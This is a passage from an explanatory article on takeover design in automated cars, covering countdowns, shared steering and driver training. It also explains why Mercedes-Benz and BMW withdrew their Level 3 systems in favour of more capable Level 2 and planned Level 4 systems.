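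Even then, help with staying in lane did not prepare drivers to change lanes. They coped with lane changes only after about ten seconds, and crashed half as often after 15 seconds of help as after two. The simulator had no side mirrors, so the crash rates themselves are a poor guide to crash rates on real roads.

Handing over control in steps can also create mode confusion. In one version of the transfer, half the participants held their lane less steadily when strong help ended after a system request. Maggi suggests they thought the system was still in control. The UN ban on automatic downgrading guards against this confusion, but it would also prevent a Level 3 car from dropping to Level 2 as one of the steps.

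### Countdowns, graded alerts and explanations

A countdown lets the driver know how much time is left to take over, and a graded alert becomes more urgent as that time runs out. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a simulator study of people woken from sleep, used both. The seat moved upright, and a voice announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. A tone sounded every five seconds and became continuous for the last five. An alarm then sounded and the car stopped.

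A countdown like this suits a planned handover because it gives a slow driver several chances to respond without startling her at the start. The study was not designed to test the countdown, so it does not show whether a countdown produces better takeovers than a plain request of the same length.

The standard takeover symbol, a pair of hands on a wheel, shows the driver what to do but not why. A message such as "right lane closed" could show her where to look first. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues tested augmented reality, which places images over the driver's view of the road. A coloured carpet showed which lanes were safe, or an arrow showed which way to go. Neither made drivers react sooner, but both helped them choose correctly between braking and changing lanes.

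This addresses a weakness, since drivers in the Delft video experiment often chose wrongly. But the display relies on the same information as shared steering. If the sensors miss a motorcycle, a green carpet could lead the driver into it. Telling the driver that the lane lines have disappeared is less ambitious but safer, because the system has to identify only why it is stopping.

### Keeping the driver involved

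Regular spells of manual driving might keep drivers alert and in practice. The best evidence comes from aviation, where Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy ran a flight simulation study in 1996. Participants monitored an automated engine display while doing other tasks, and at first they missed many of the automation's failures. After ten minutes of doing the monitoring job by hand, they caught significantly more of its later failures.

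Nobody has shown that scheduled periods of manual driving work over months of ordinary use. They would also add more of the transitions that cause trouble. On a four-hour trip, ten minutes of manual driving after every 40 minutes of automation would mean four manual periods and eight extra transitions. The car could choose a quiet, straight stretch of road for each transition. The schedule should not depend on the driver's attention, since drivers in Merat's simulator did better when control returned at a fixed time than when it returned because they had looked away. People who paid for automation may also resent being told to drive.

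Required inputs are less disruptive, but they have to involve the right kind of attention. On the Swedish test track, keeping hands on the wheel did not change how many drivers hit an obstacle. In BMW's newer Level 2 system, the driver confirms a lane change by looking at the side mirror, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. This input is more relevant because it makes her look towards the lane she is about to enter, but it does nothing for her attention between lane changes.

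Shared steering can also keep a Level 2 driver involved throughout the trip. *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* (Nakade, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that lets the driver steer without switching the automation off. For example, the system can keep helping when the driver moves over to give a cyclist room.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compares shared steering with a system that gave up control when drivers pushed the wheel and took it back about a second after they stopped pushing. Wearing virtual-reality headsets, 24 people overtook traffic on a simulated country road. On every automated drive, the system steered without warning towards a motorcyclist it had failed to detect. Drivers responded sooner with shared steering and left more time before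 a possible collision.

The response times may differ partly because the researchers measured a different sign of the driver's response for each system. Participants also knew that the automation might fail, and it failed every time, so the experiment cannot show whether shared steering keeps people alert after months without a failure. Some participants disliked the resistance they felt when they disagreed with the system. That resistance is hard to remove entirely, because the driver feels what the system is about to do through the same forces.

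### Training drivers

Training can teach a driver which button to press, what the symbols mean and where the system's limits are. It should help most with the mechanics of taking over. Drivers in experiments respond sooner once they have practised, and two of the slowest drivers on the Swedish test track had pressed the buttons wrongly. A few practice takeovers when the owner collects the car might prevent such mistakes, though an owner who rarely gets a takeover request may need to repeat the practice.

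Training is less likely to correct overreliance. Muslim and Itoh doubt that instructions or short courses can eliminate it. The drivers who hit obstacles on the test track had heard about the system's limits beforehand, and drivers soon judge a system by their own experience as well as by any warning.

Training also cannot make up for limits that the manufacturer has not disclosed. Even an owner who had studied Ford's manual would not have learned that BlueCruise might not slow for a stationary vehicle.

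### Why Mercedes-Benz and BMW dropped Level 3

Mercedes-Benz introduced its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022 and in the United States in late 2023. BMW followed in March 2024 with Personal Pilot L3, a €6,000 option on the 7 Series. Both companies left Level 3 out of their updated models in 2026. According to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, Mercedes called its decision temporary.

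Both companies gave commercial reasons. Mercedes cited middling demand and high production costs, according to a news report on Slashdot. Heise reports that a BMW spokesperson cited limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand. In March 2026, BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said demand was not yet high enough to make Level 3 profitable, but BMW would pursue it if a viable business model emerged.

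Narrow operating conditions help explain the limited benefit. Electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* reports that BMW's system worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h. Drive Pilot eventually reached 95 km/h in Germany. In the United States it worked only in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), on certain highways in California and Nevada. Owners there paid for the equipment and then $2,500 a year to use it, according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*.

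Suppose a BMW owner spent 20 minutes a week in traffic jams where the system worked. Over three years she would use it for 52 hours, at a cost of about €115 an hour.

TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) accepts that the price and narrow conditions kept the system a novelty, but adds that BMW had "managed rather than solved" the more basic problem of the handover. This is the analysts' judgement, and neither company gave it as a reason. S&P Global argues instead that the early systems worked technically but made no commercial sense. It also points to liability, which falls on the manufacturer while a Level 3 system is driving.

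Neither company appears to have published how its customers' takeovers went, so the withdrawals do not show that Level 3 handovers were dangerous. But the commercial and technical explanations are connected, because the low speeds that made the systems less useful also made the handovers easier. A system that worked at 130 km/h would have been more useful to drivers, but the car would have travelled more than twice as far during a ten-second takeover request.

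### More capable supervised systems

Both companies are now concentrating on Level 2 systems that do more. BMW's replacement allows hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h. On the iX3, it is part of a €1,450 package that also stops the car at red lights. *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* (Ashby, 2026) reports that Mercedes plans to introduce hands-free motorway driving in Germany at the end of 2026 and across the United States during 2027. Another system, due in both countries in the first half of 2027, will follow a whole navigation route, including junctions and city traffic. *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* (Bierenkoven) reports that selected owners in California can try the new software from December 2026.

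The case for the change is that the driver is never allowed to look away. A driver who is supervising properly already knows what is around her when she has to act, and she doesn't have to put down a book first. The systems also cost less and work on far more roads, which lets many more people use them. If they reduce fatigue or prevent ordinary mistakes, their total benefit could exceed that of a Level 3 system few people bought.

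The argument against this design is that the driver must now catch every failure the system misses, usually without a request to take over. Drivers will also supervise for much longer. Someone who uses a door-to-door system for an hour on each of 250 working days would supervise for 250 hours a year, compared with about 17 hours of Level 3 driving for the BMW owner in traffic jams. Much of that supervision would be among pedestrians, cyclists and crossing traffic.

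Manufacturers also have a legal incentive to sell Level 2 systems, because they avoid much of the liability they would take on at Level 3. The driver remains responsible for supervising the system, which people do badly. Good driver monitoring can reduce this risk, but it failed in both BlueCruise crashes.

### Cars that need no fallback driver

Level 4 automation avoids the problem in another way, because nobody in the car has to respond to a request to take over. A passenger in a Waymo taxi can sleep. If the taxi cannot continue, it has to stop by itself, possibly somewhere awkward.

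A privately owned Level 4 car might still have a steering wheel, and its owner might take over when the car reached the edge of its operating area. She could take as long as she liked to respond, because the car would have to stop safely without her if she never did. The system must therefore handle everything it meets within its operating conditions, including the rare events that a Level 3 system could pass to a person.

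BMW is also signalling a move towards Level 4, according to TechInsights. Mercedes and the chipmaker NVIDIA are working on an "L4-ready" version of the new S-Class. The term means that the car is designed to support a Level 4 system, not that customers can already use one without supervision.

### Manufacturers still pursuing Level 3

S&P Global reports that other carmakers, from China to North America, have confirmed plans for Level 3. General Motors announced in October 2025 that it would introduce eyes-off driving in 2028, starting with the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ.

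China's industry ministry approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, both for particular roads. One, from Changan, could drive itself in traffic jams at up to 50 km/h, and the other, from BAIC's Arcfox brand, at up to 80 km/h. The German systems that sold poorly had similar limits. China's new mandatory standard gives manufacturers common rules, though its lane-change requirement may add to the cost of slow systems like these.

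In Europe, a Level 3 system needs both technical approval and a national law that permits its use. S&P Global lists Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany among the few countries that have changed their laws to allow it. By contrast, BMW can offer its approved Level 2 system in 60 countries, according to electrive. S&P Global expects Level 2 systems to spread much faster than Level 3 up to 2030, although cheaper sensors and better software should make later Level 3 cars more viable than the first ones.
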